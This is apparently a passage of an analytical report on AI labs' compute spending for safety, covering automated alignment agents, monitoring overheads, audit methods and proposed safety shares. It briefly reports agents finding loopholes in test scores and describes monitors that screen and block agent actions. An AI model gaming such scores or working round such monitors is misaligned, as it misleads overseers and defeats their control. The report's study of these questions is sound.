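| Rate per agent-hour | What it covers | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents | 10,000 agents, as a share of $16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Inference only (August) | $35 million | $350 million | 2% |
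| $22.50 | Inference and training (April) | $197 million | $2 billion | 12% |

A thousand agents would be a small expense for a leading laboratory at either rate, and even 10,000 would use less than a fifth of that budget. If OpenAI's 2023 pledge is read as worth $1.2 billion over four years, it would pay for about 1,500 agents at the higher rate.

The two rates cover different costs, and the projects used different models and agent setups, so the difference between the rates doesn't show that the price fell from April to August.

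#### Why the totals may be too low

Both projects trained very small models. Those in the August study averaged about 4 billion parameters, and training them cost about $1 per agent-hour on the estimate above. A model with a trillion parameters is 250 times larger. If training costs rise in proportion and the agents test ideas at the same pace, training would cost $250 per agent-hour, or $254 with inference included. A thousand agents would then cost $2.2 billion a year, and 10,000 would cost $22 billion, more than OpenAI's whole cloud bill for 2025. This is a crude estimate, since many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and a laboratory would test only some of its ideas on its largest model. Still, it shows that the cost of 10,000 agents depends much more on the size of the models they train than on the cost of running the agents themselves.

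The agents also had problems on which a half-hour experiment gives a clear answer. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model works on something for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Anthropic likewise says that it chose weak-to-strong supervision because it was unusually easy to automate. (Whether progress on tasks with a clear score would carry over to the rest of alignment research is a separate question.)

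Neither rate includes the cost of human labor. If one person supervised ten agents for 2,000 hours a year at $150 an hour, each agent would cost an extra $30,000 a year, nearly doubling the total at the $4 rate. Wen and colleagues spent much less time checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent devising them, but they expect some future ideas to be hard to verify.

People would also have to supply the problems. At 800 agent-hours per project, 10,000 agents would complete 109,500 projects like the first one in a year. Nobody has a list of 109,500 alignment problems with scores that agents can't easily game. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. A laboratory could put more agents on each problem instead, but even nine agents began to repeat each other when they had no separate directions.

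#### Why they may be too high

Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly. If the same work cost a fifth as much a year later, 10,000 agents would cost $394 million instead of the $2 billion they would cost at the April rate. The published rates may also overstate what a laboratory pays to run its own models, if Anthropic counted its API calls at list price.

However, a laboratory might spend these savings on running a more capable model or letting each agent think for longer. The rapid growth in inference use by OpenAI's researchers suggests that it would. The budget for 10,000 agents might then stay the same while the quality of their work improved.

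### Grants of $100 million

In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that powerful AI may arrive soon and that safety funders have spent far too little. In his view, they can't spend enough through hiring in the time available, but they can by paying for automated labour. He wanted them to announce in advance that they would fund $100 million or more of compute for a project that could use it well.

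The funder would pay in stages, with a larger grant after each success. The applicant and the funder would first agree on a measure of safety, and the applicant would then have to show that safety, by that measure, improves as spending rises. The amounts in the first four columns are Hobbhahn's examples. The last column shows how many agents the pipeline money could run for a year, calculated from the April rate.

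| Stage | Compute and running the pipeline | Staff and other costs | Total | Agents for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that it scales | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million | 15 |
| Expand | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million | 51 |
| Large scale | $100 million | $8 million | $108 million | 507 |

If returns still hadn't diminished, the project could try to grow to $1 billion, enough for about 5,000 agents.

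Hobbhahn chose these sums to signal a serious public commitment, which he thought people able to run such a project would need because they had good alternatives. He did not derive them from an amount of research that needs doing. Spending on the pipeline roughly triples and then grows tenfold. Leike gave a similar explanation for OpenAI's 20%, which also had to be large enough to look serious. But OpenAI promised its full amount before anyone knew how to use it, while Hobbhahn's applicants would first get $3 million of compute and have to show results.

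#### Pipelines and research

The idea builds on Hobbhahn's earlier post, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, which separates two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, people design a procedure and AI systems carry it out at scale. Examples include generating test scenarios and labelling the features that interpretability researchers find inside a network. In research automation, AI systems take over more and more of the research itself, including coming up with ideas. Hobbhahn thought that many pipelines could be automated immediately, but he was much more sceptical that the models of the time could do research.

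Anthropic's projects fall between the two. The agents chose their own methods and designed their own experiments, which is more than Hobbhahn expected of models at the time. But people chose the problem and how to score it beforehand, as they would for a pipeline.

Most of the uses Hobbhahn suggested for the $100 million are also close to pipelines. One is training monitors by having some AI systems attempt harmful actions while others try to catch them. Another is automated auditing, in which agents invent realistic situations that might lead a model to misbehave. Hobbhahn disclosed that Apollo sells monitoring built on this kind of research, so he has some stake in the answer. He called automating conceptual alignment research the "holy grail" for such a grant, but he found current models surprisingly bad at it and expected many such grants to fail early.

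In the earlier post he asked what safety method could turn $1 billion of compute into predictable gains. To find out, he proposed giving a new organisation $2.5 million, with $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments and $400,000 for a final test. The $400,000 would cover six runs, each twice as large as the one before, costing from $6,300 to $200,000. If safety improved steadily across the runs, the funder would pay for larger ones. If not, the organisation would close or try something else.

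Extending that series by eight more doublings, up to a single run of $51 million, would cost about $102 million in total. Raising the total to $1 billion would pay for only about three more doublings. Most of the information about whether a method scales would therefore come from the cheaper runs, and the last few runs would be worth their price mainly for the safety work they produce.

#### Can the measure survive the money?

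Hobbhahn's plan depends on a measure of safety that stays meaningful as spending grows. His example is the number of distinct and seriously misaligned features that interpretability tools find in a model, as judged by a human expert. A project could raise this count without making any model safer, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Hobbhahn conceded that this might happen to all the measures, but thought it would at least provide useful negative evidence and a reason to stop the affected programme.

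One commenter replied that $100 million is a large share of all the money available for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. The commenter argued that a project would justify the grant only if doing very well on its measure solved a large share of the problem, and that counting misaligned features might not do so. Another commenter worried that separate organisations would each pursue their own measure when they could achieve more by working openly together.

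The staged grants would help with the first worry, since researchers might notice a bad measure at the $3 million stage. But the April project suggests that they might miss it. The researchers on that project had worked hard to make their test problems resistant to cheating, and nine agents still found loopholes that none of the researchers had foreseen. A $100 million grant could pay for more than 5,000 projects of that size, with all their agents searching for ways to raise the same score.

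## What share of compute goes to safety now, and could a promise of more be checked?

Running 10,000 automated alignment researchers at the prices of Anthropic's first two projects would cost between 2% and 12% of a budget the size of OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill. Whether that would be a big increase depends on what laboratories already spend on safety, and only Anthropic seems to have published a measurement of that. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems, how closely it oversees them, and how it divides its compute. The compute figures come from a single week, 13 to 20 July.

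### Anthropic's week in July

About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D that week went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of this work. If the evaluations include routine tests of new models, alignment research got less than 6%. But the 6% leaves out work that served safety and capabilities equally.

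As a share of everything Anthropic runs, safety got 2.4% if R&D took 40% of the company's compute, or 4.2% if R&D took 70%.

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni, Business Today, Infobae and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* report that safety work received 12% of the compute used in AI-driven R&D. Ghaffary's range of 6 to 12% makes sense only on this reading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven R&D made up 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute, which would make the figure a measure of automation rather than safety. EconoTimes published its short account five weeks after the others and is almost certainly wrong.

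AI-driven research can have used at most about half of all R&D compute, because 12% of its compute went to safety and all safety work together used only 6% of R&D compute. If AI-driven research used 25% of R&D compute, for example, its safety work used 3% of the total. The other 3% was spread over the remaining three quarters of R&D, where safety's share was only 4%.

Large training runs may explain why safety has a bigger share of the AI-driven work. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. If people direct those training runs while agents mostly run smaller experiments, the AI-driven total leaves out the biggest capabilities projects, which raises safety's share. The 12% would then not be evidence of a special effort to automate safety research.

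A single week is also a poor sample because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of compute for R&D, of which 6 go to safety and 40 to one large training run. In a week when the chips for that run serve customers instead, safety's share of R&D compute rises from 6% to 10%, although safety researchers have no more chips than before. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which would show how much the share varies. It also expects the numbers to shift if companies agree to slow frontier development.

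### 30,000 agents and their monitors

In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's alignment project in April used nine agents. At the two rates from the alignment projects, $4 and $22.50 per agent-hour, running 30,000 agents for a year would cost between $1.1 billion and $5.9 billion.

If 12% of those agents worked on safety, there would be 3,600 of them, costing $130 million to $710 million a year. The largest grant in Hobbhahn's example would pay for about a seventh as many. The estimate of 3,600 is rough because it applies a compute share from July to a count of agents from August and assumes that safety agents use as much compute as the others.

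Most of these agents probably aren't automated alignment researchers in the sense OpenAI meant in 2023. Anthropic rates its R&D work on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint reports that Claude had reached the second-highest level, "leads", for 26% of the work in August. At that level, a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while the AI system does most of the task. No area Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy.

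Monitoring the agents also takes compute. An online monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it screened more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second monitor checks records of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

AI systems therefore do nearly all of the monitoring, and the compute they need will grow with the number of agents. A laboratory that ran ten times as many automated alignment researchers would need roughly ten times as much compute to monitor them, unless it found a method that used less compute or monitored each agent less closely.

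### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

In August, OpenAI introduced a safety monitoring system with a 20% compute overhead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reports that the system covers the riskiest work and that OpenAI won't bill customers for the extra compute. The overhead's share of OpenAI's total compute depends on how much work the system covers.

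The published figures differ in almost every respect:

| Figure | What it counts | What it is a percentage of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 6% | Safety work | R&D compute | One week in July 2026 |
| Anthropic, about 12% | Safety work | Compute used in AI-driven R&D | The same week |
| OpenAI, about 20% | Monitoring | Compute used by the work it monitors | From August 2026 |

No two of these figures can be added together. The first two overlap, because AI-driven safety work counts towards both. The third comes from a different company and measures overhead added to the work, while the others measure shares of a total. The figures also don't show that OpenAI spends three times as large a share of its compute on safety as Anthropic does.

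Anthropic's 12% may not include its monitors. If they used 20 units of compute for every 100 used by the agents, as OpenAI's do, they would take up 17% of the combined 120, which is more than 12%. Perhaps Anthropic's monitors use less compute, or Anthropic counts them separately from safety work. AI-driven R&D may also include many training experiments that need little monitoring.

OpenAI hasn't published a measured share for safety as a whole. A share measured in the summer, during its safety testing, would have been very different from one measured in the spring. But the day before Anthropic released its figures, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and it released the first six.

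Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published what share of their compute goes to safety. Business Today reports that Anthropic suggested other laboratories publish comparable measurements and admitted that no standard method exists. Without a standard method, a laboratory that counted routine product testing as safety could report twice Anthropic's share while doing less alignment research.

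### More staff and a delayed model

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several changes that favour safety, but gave no compute figure for any of them. The company postponed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first stage of making a model, when it learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said no security or safety incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes his explanation that the company wanted to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

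Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It is unclear how many of them will do alignment research. Security appears to be a large part of the effort, since the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

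The new alignment staff will need compute. Much alignment work uses little of it, but people who used to work on reinforcement learning and pre-training are likely to propose experiments that use a lot.

The delay could free a lot of compute for safety researchers, at least until January. Anthropic could instead use those chips to serve customers or run other capabilities experiments. If it uses them to serve customers, the published safety share will rise because total R&D compute will have fallen. An outsider would need to know how many chip-hours safety researchers used, as well as the percentage, to tell whether they had gained anything.

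Two other measures affect how Anthropic uses its compute but don't directly change how much goes to safety. The company has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, which should make the models harder to steal. Most of the work on such a cluster may still be ordinary training and inference, so counting all of its chips as safety compute would be wrong. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. During those 14 days, the same chips can run research agents on an older model.

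Amodei called the delays costly, and six weeks is a substantial concession when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A promise of compute would be a different commitment, since a company could delay a model without giving alignment researchers any more chips, or give them a fifth of its compute and still train the next model on schedule.

### How to count the chips

In its September release, Anthropic described its compute as one of the easier parts of AI research to verify. The company said this could make compute "a critical lever in a future pacing effort" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Pacing here means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. Counting chips is easier than judging the quality of research, but establishing what the chips were used for is difficult.

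Dean and Larsen set out a procedure for this in November 2026, in four steps.

**The company logs its workloads in a database.** Each entry records the GPU-hours used, the type of chip and the time. For R&D, the entry also includes the code, the datasets and the name of the person responsible, and it identifies any agent that launched the job and any jobs or agents that the job launched. For customer use, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the data feeds into training. For monitoring, it identifies the work being monitored.

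**The company classifies the work.** It first converts GPU-hours on different chips to a common unit. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities. Capabilities work includes training more capable models, experiments to improve algorithms or data, and any inference that supports them. Anything that advances capabilities at all counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps with safety. The company also estimates how much compute is idle, including spare chips, machines under repair and new racks not yet in use.

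**The company publishes the split.** Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. The report would explain the method, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

**An outside auditor verifies the report.**

These logs would clear up much of the confusion over the existing figures. An auditor could separate monitoring from safety research, because the log entry for each monitoring job would identify the work being monitored. The auditor could also use the same logs to calculate safety's share of R&D compute, of AI-driven R&D compute or of the company's total compute.

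Dean and Larsen illustrate the published split with two invented companies, one developing AI as fast as it can and one under an agreement to slow down. The last row of the table below is 100% minus the other two rows.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
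| Everything else | 15% | 29% |

Pacing takes 46 percentage points of compute away from capabilities. Customers get 32 of them, and the other 14 go to the remaining uses, which without pacing are non-capabilities R&D (4%), classifiers that check for misuse (4%), and idle compute (7%). If the classifiers grow in proportion to customer use, to about 10%, and 7% is still idle, non-capabilities R&D would get about 12%, three times its share without pacing.

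A limit on capabilities compute is therefore different from a promise of safety compute. The company in the second column could keep within its limit and still give all 14 of those points to its customers. Alignment researchers might benefit anyway by having more time before more capable models arrived, but they would gain chips only if the company also promised a minimum for safety.

### Would the count be accurate enough?

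Companies could game such disclosures, and Dean and Larsen themselves don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company were trying hard to mislead the auditor. This is their own estimate, and no auditor has yet tested it on a laboratory. (The number has no connection to Anthropic's 6%.)

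That error would affect a promise differently depending on whether it is 6 percentage points of all compute or 6% of the reported figure. The table shows the worst case for each.

| Reported share of all compute | Error of 6 percentage points | Error of 6% of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D, 20% | Up to 26% | Up to 21.2% |
| Safety, 20% | As low as 14% | As low as 18.8% |
| Safety, 4% | As low as zero | As low as 3.8% |

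On the first reading, an audit could confirm a large change, like a cut in a company's capabilities R&D from 66% to 20%. It could also distinguish a laboratory that gave 20% of its compute to safety from one that gave 5%. But it couldn't confirm a safety share as small as today's, or an increase from 4% to 8%. Checking a smaller promise would take a more accurate audit, at least if the auditor relied on the overall split.

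The random sample of projects would help with small shares. It can reveal that some compute is in the wrong category long before it can show how much. Suppose a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category belongs elsewhere, and an auditor would recognise a misplaced project. The chance that a sample of 30 projects includes at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 2% of the compute is in the wrong category, the chance falls to 45%. Taking a sample every two weeks would raise it to 95% after five samples, or ten weeks.

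To check a safety promise, the auditor would also need a definition of safety, because work that falls outside capabilities isn't always safety work. Westover and Sheffield, for instance, exclude both narrow safety work and some narrow product development from their capabilities category. Without a definition of safety, a company that promised 20% of its compute for alignment research could meet part of the promise with product work that makes no model more capable.

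Westover and Sheffield want reasonable experts to agree on how to classify an activity, even when those experts disagree about how much it helps capabilities. The simplest rule that meets this aim counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower rule, partly because it lets a company under a capabilities limit use the rest of its compute for safety. If their rule proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemptions for safety or product development. Dropping the safety exemption would simplify a limit on capabilities, but an auditor would then have no safety category for checking a promise of more safety compute.

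They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. That is reasonable when the purpose is to restrict compute, but it means theoretical alignment research would hardly appear in the accounts, however valuable it was.

### Who would look at the logs?

Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams'. Their job will include monitoring measurements like those Anthropic published in September, so they may be able to check the next figure like the 6% against the company's own records. In November Amodei called for legislation requiring frontier companies to embed such evaluators and give them access like an employee's.

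METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research gives some idea of how such a check could work. Despite Anthropic's heavy redactions, METR could state its main conclusions freely. It also had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

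Under such terms, a compute share should be easier to verify than a claim about what made research faster. An evaluator could confirm that the logs support a figure of 6%, or 20%, without revealing which experiments the company ran. Readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgement on doubtful cases, but would no longer depend only on the company's word.

A company should also face a penalty for getting the figure wrong. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, then move them as soon as possible to somewhere with stronger liability, such as a company's financial reports. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers more carefully to avoid making a false statement. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, two days after Dean and Larsen published their proposal, so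 it could now include the figure in its reports to public investors.

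## What shares have been proposed, how were they derived, and who would pay?

Anthropic gave 6% of its R&D compute to safety in July 2026, well below what outside researchers have asked for. They have proposed a quarter or a third, though of different totals and at different times. The proposals also differ on whether that compute should come from capabilities research or from customers.

### A third of the research budget

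In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers called for a large increase in spending on safety. They wanted safety and ethical use to receive no less than a third of what developers spend on AI R&D, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). They justified this by the seriousness of the risks and didn't calculate how much research it would take to reduce them.

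An R&D budget covers salaries and data as well as compute, so a third of the budget may not buy a third of the compute. If a laboratory spends $10 billion on R&D, $7 billion of it on compute, a third of the budget is $3.3 billion. If the safety teams spend 70% of that on compute, as the laboratory does overall, they get a third of the R&D compute. If they hire more people and spend only 40% on compute, they get 19%. "Ethical use" could also include much work unrelated to alignment.

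If labs divide compute the same way they divide money, the hypothetical lab from earlier, which has 100 units of compute and uses 55 for R&D, would have to devote about 18 units to safety.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about pacing automated AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the necessary tools. A week later, in August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four options for starting within the United States:

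- a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable
- minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research
- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI R&D, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a ceiling on the risk each company may impose, for example 1% existential risk per month, with outside assessors judging the risk

Under the second option, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capabilities R&D. The AI Futures Project wants to restrict capabilities research because AI systems that automate AI R&D could otherwise become far more capable within months. A slower pace would allow more safety research before the most dangerous systems exist and give society more time to react.

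The 25% is a share of all the company's compute, six to ten times the 2.4 to 4.2% implied by Anthropic's July figure. The AI Futures Project offers the 25% for safety and 70% for customers only as examples, without deriving them. It notes that a high enough minimum for customers would slow frontier development by itself. A company that gave customers 90% and safety 5% would have the same 5% left for capabilities. The 25% is therefore a judgement about how to divide the other 95% between revenue and safety.

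The AI Futures Project would start much lower, with a minimum of about 5%. At that level, little would go wrong even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise the minimum once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress. The group recommends piloting 5 to 20% now. It is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the Automated Coder milestone, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

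Publication is meant to spare auditors from deciding whether a project is really about safety. They would only have to check whether the company had published its code and results. A company that used this compute for capabilities would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies might keep their best production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, and they would then learn less about their actual models from the research. The proposal allows some redactions for this reason.

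Even so, the safety work would advance capabilities somewhat. When the AI Futures Project modelled the policy, it assumed that the 25% of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. Dean and Larsen's later limit on capabilities R&D has no separate minimum for safety.

The AI Futures Project has reservations about a constant share because it adds most of its time early on, when models are less capable. The group would prefer to slow down later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with alignment. It thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be better, but harder to run and easier for a hostile government to abuse. A risk ceiling might also do little for long-run alignment research, since a company could satisfy the assessors by keeping its near-term risk low.

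### Gan's model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks which source of extra safety compute burdens customers less. Gan models one laboratory over a "takeoff period" that starts with the Automated Coder milestone and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The laboratory gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

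A regulator chooses new shares to minimise the probability of catastrophe, which here means that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator faces two limits. Customers may lose at most a set percentage of the service they would have received during the takeoff period (11.5% in the main case). No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the laboratory.

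Research speed in the model follows this rule:

*speed ∝ productivity of the current model × (research share × total compute)^0.5*

Halving the research share cuts the speed to about 71% of its original level. The most capable model in the scenario makes research ten times as productive as the first model does.

Some of the danger accumulates with every month that a dangerous model is in use, and the rest with every step up in capability, however long the step takes. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger from then on. Slowing down gives this knowledge more time to accumulate before each step, but it also lengthens exposure at each capability level.

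The table shows what happens if the laboratory raises its safety share from 5% to 10% for the whole period. The figures are calculated from Gan's equations, using the paper's baseline assumption that services to customers rise with the square root of the compute allocated to those services.

| | Customers pay | Capabilities research pays |
|---|---|---|
| Research, safety and customer shares | 50%, 10%, 40% | 45%, 10%, 45% |
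| Speed of capabilities research | Unchanged | 5% slower |
| End of the takeoff period | Month 18 | Month 18.6 |
| Services to customers | 6% lower throughout | Better models arrive later |

How much an 18-day delay affects customers depends on how many of the capabilities research chips they can use once the takeoff period ends and the laboratory no longer needs that research. If they can use all of them, their share rises from 45% to 95%, and the delay means they lose 18 days of that much larger service. If they can use none of them, they lose only 18 days of access to better models.

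Gan's threshold follows from this. It is better to take compute from customers than from capabilities research if customers would have more than 63.5% of the compute after the takeoff period. Below that, capabilities research should give up some compute too. Equivalently, the compute should come from customers if they could use more than about 37% of what capabilities research releases.

Anthropic's prospectus, as Gan quotes it, partly supports each case. The company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. It also says demand has historically exceeded its capacity, which suggests that customers would take whatever became available. But it warns that if its needs change, it may be left with infrastructure poorly suited to them. For example, chips in a data centre designed for training might not serve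 customers well.

The same transfer causes less delay if the laboratory starts with a larger research share, because five percentage points is a tenth of a 50% share but only about a fifteenth of a 73% share. Above a research share of 64%, capabilities research is the cheaper source even if customers could use everything it released. Gan reports that, according to one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses may include free users and idle chips as well as research, but the figure suggests that the paper's baseline may understate the case for taking compute from capabilities research.

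#### From 75% to 51%

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, customer-funded safety research reduces it to 51% in the baseline. If the chance is 25%, the same policy reduces it to 14%. Also allowing cuts to capabilities research lowers either figure by less than one additional percentage point.

In both results, the policy removes about 48% of the total hazard. Gan adds up the monthly hazard over the whole period and converts the total into a probability. Under the standard formula, *probability = 1 − e^(−total hazard)*, the results imply that the total falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. If the policy removed the same share for someone who put the danger at 5%, the risk would fall to about 2.6%.

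The starting probability (75%) and the length of the takeoff period (18 months) are inputs taken from the AI Futures Project's discussion of risk ceilings. The group said it was highly uncertain and gave both figures "for the sake of example". Gan likewise describes the results as a conditional scenario built from judgements about risk, not as estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

Achieving this reduction takes about 22% of customers' compute, which under the square-root rule corresponds to a steady 11.5% loss of services. Customers' share of compute falls from 45% to 35%, and safety's rises from 5% to about 15%. The paper seems to use about this allocation, because Gan also states the threshold as a 34% jump in services when the takeoff period ends, which is what raising customers' share from 35% to 63.5% would produce. In the model, tripling safety's share is therefore associated with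 roughly halving the danger.

The tripling depends on how much service the regulator lets customers lose, so a different limit would give a different share. If customers could lose 34.5% of their services, three times as much, taking compute from capabilities research would sacrifice less value than taking it from customers, whatever customers could do with the released chips. Customers would already have so little compute left that each further unit would be very valuable to them.

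The halving depends on how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. In Gan's model, slowing capabilities research becomes more attractive if a lot of safety progress happens without dedicated compute, because that progress gets more time. The model also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. A laboratory with ten times as many chips would learn no faster from a 15% share, so the model can't be used to estimate how many chips automated alignment research needs.

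Gan also finds that a laboratory should give safety more compute, relative to customers, early in the takeoff period than late, because knowledge gained in the first month reduces the danger in every later month, and because customers value extra compute more as the models improve. This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to begin with 5% and raise the minimum gradually, unless the government finishes raising it before the takeoff period begins.

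The AI Futures Project's final minimums would cause a much longer delay than anything in Gan's baseline policy. If capabilities research got 5% of compute and Gan's other assumptions stayed the same, the takeoff period would last about 33 months instead of 18, which exceeds Gan's 12-month limit on delay. If leakage from safety research raised the effective capabilities share to 10%, the period would last about 28 months, which is within the limit.

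### A quarter by 205 points

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post from 19 November 2026, proposes a commitment to a safety share that rises with AI capabilities. The share would reach 25% by the time the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reached 205. Because ptd doesn't say what total the 25% is a share of, it could mean 25 units in the invented laboratory or, if it refers to R&D compute, about 14.

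The 25% share is based on nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs "at the lower bound", and 25% is the midpoint.

ptd derives the 205 by comparing the damage from a nuclear disaster with the damage from an AI attack. Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, caused about $700 billion of damage. The most damaging AI attack so far, on ptd's account, was the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which caused $3 billion to $6 billion of damage. The strongest public model at the time scored 169. An increase of 5 points used to correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete, so ptd assumes that every 5 points also doubles the danger.

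Chernobyl did 117 to 233 times as much damage as the hack, or 6.9 to 7.9 doublings. At 5 points per doubling, AI reaches Chernobyl's level at an index of 203 to 208.

The trigger depends almost entirely on the assumption that danger doubles every 5 points, which ptd admits is a heavy simplification. The trigger would be 186 to 189 if danger doubled every 2.5 points, and 238 to 248 if it doubled every 10. A model's ability to work on longer tasks is also a poor measure of the damage it could do, since damage depends on who uses the model and how well everyone else has prepared.

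#### Does the nuclear comparison support 25%?

The comparison shows that an industry can spend around a quarter of its construction costs on safety and still build things. That is useful against the claim that 25% is absurd, but it is a weak way to find the right number for alignment research.

The share depends partly on what counts as safety. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a 2010 study by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff on quality assurance, the rules that make builders document and trace every weld and component. The staff estimated that these rules alone added 15 to 25% to construction costs, compared with risk-based rules. That is almost as much as ptd's range for all safety measures. The estimate is also for the extra cost of a particular set of rules, and an industry can have a high safety share because its rules are inefficient.

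Capital costs are also a poor comparison for spending on alignment research. A plant's builders pay for containment buildings and backup cooling, which engineers already understand, and the share of cost that goes to safety depends on what it takes to satisfy a regulator. Alignment researchers are still looking for methods that work, and no regulator has set a standard for them to meet. The closer AI equivalent is probably the compute a company uses to monitor its agents or check for misuse. OpenAI's monitoring overhead of about 20% happens to be close to ptd's range, but that compute is not used for research.

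Finally, if 20 to 30% really is a lower bound, its midpoint is a minimum for nuclear plants and not a typical figure.

#### How late is 205?

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 on 11 November, 31 points below the trigger. The score would reach the trigger in about two years if it rose 15 points a year, or in about one year if it rose 30. METR found that capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before, which makes the shorter estimate more plausible.

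ptd cites a forecast that AI will surpass top experts at 210. The 25% commitment would therefore apply only at the end of Gan's takeoff period, when most of the danger that early research could have reduced has already passed or is about to arrive. ptd acknowledges that 25% at that point looks like "a bad joke" next to plans that restrict capabilities research to less than 20% of compute. The argument for it is political, since companies might accept a moderate commitment with a definite trigger, and that would set a precedent for stricter ones.

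The last column below converts each proposal into units for the invented laboratory.

| Proposal | Safety share | Share of what | When | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and others | At least a third | AI R&D budgets | From 2023 | 18, if compute follows money |
| AI Futures Project | 5%, rising to 25% | All compute | By about Automated Coder | 5, rising to 25 |
| Gan, baseline | About 15%, as calculated above | All compute | From Automated Coder | 15 |
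| ptd | 25%, then more | Compute, total unnamed | By 205 ECI points | 14 or 25 |

These figures come from a sense of how serious the risk is, an example, a limit on lost services, and another industry's costs. None is based on a list of alignment problems or a number of automated researchers.

### Would a laboratory pay?

Because compute is fungible, a laboratory can easily give chips to alignment research and later take them back. Those chips could otherwise make money, either by running inference for paying customers now or through capabilities research that produces the models the laboratory will sell next year. Alignment research may also improve products, but a laboratory has less reason to fund the part that matters only for future systems.

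Competition adds to the pressure. Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. Each company may therefore agree that a slowdown would be safer but refuse to go first. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could weaken its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

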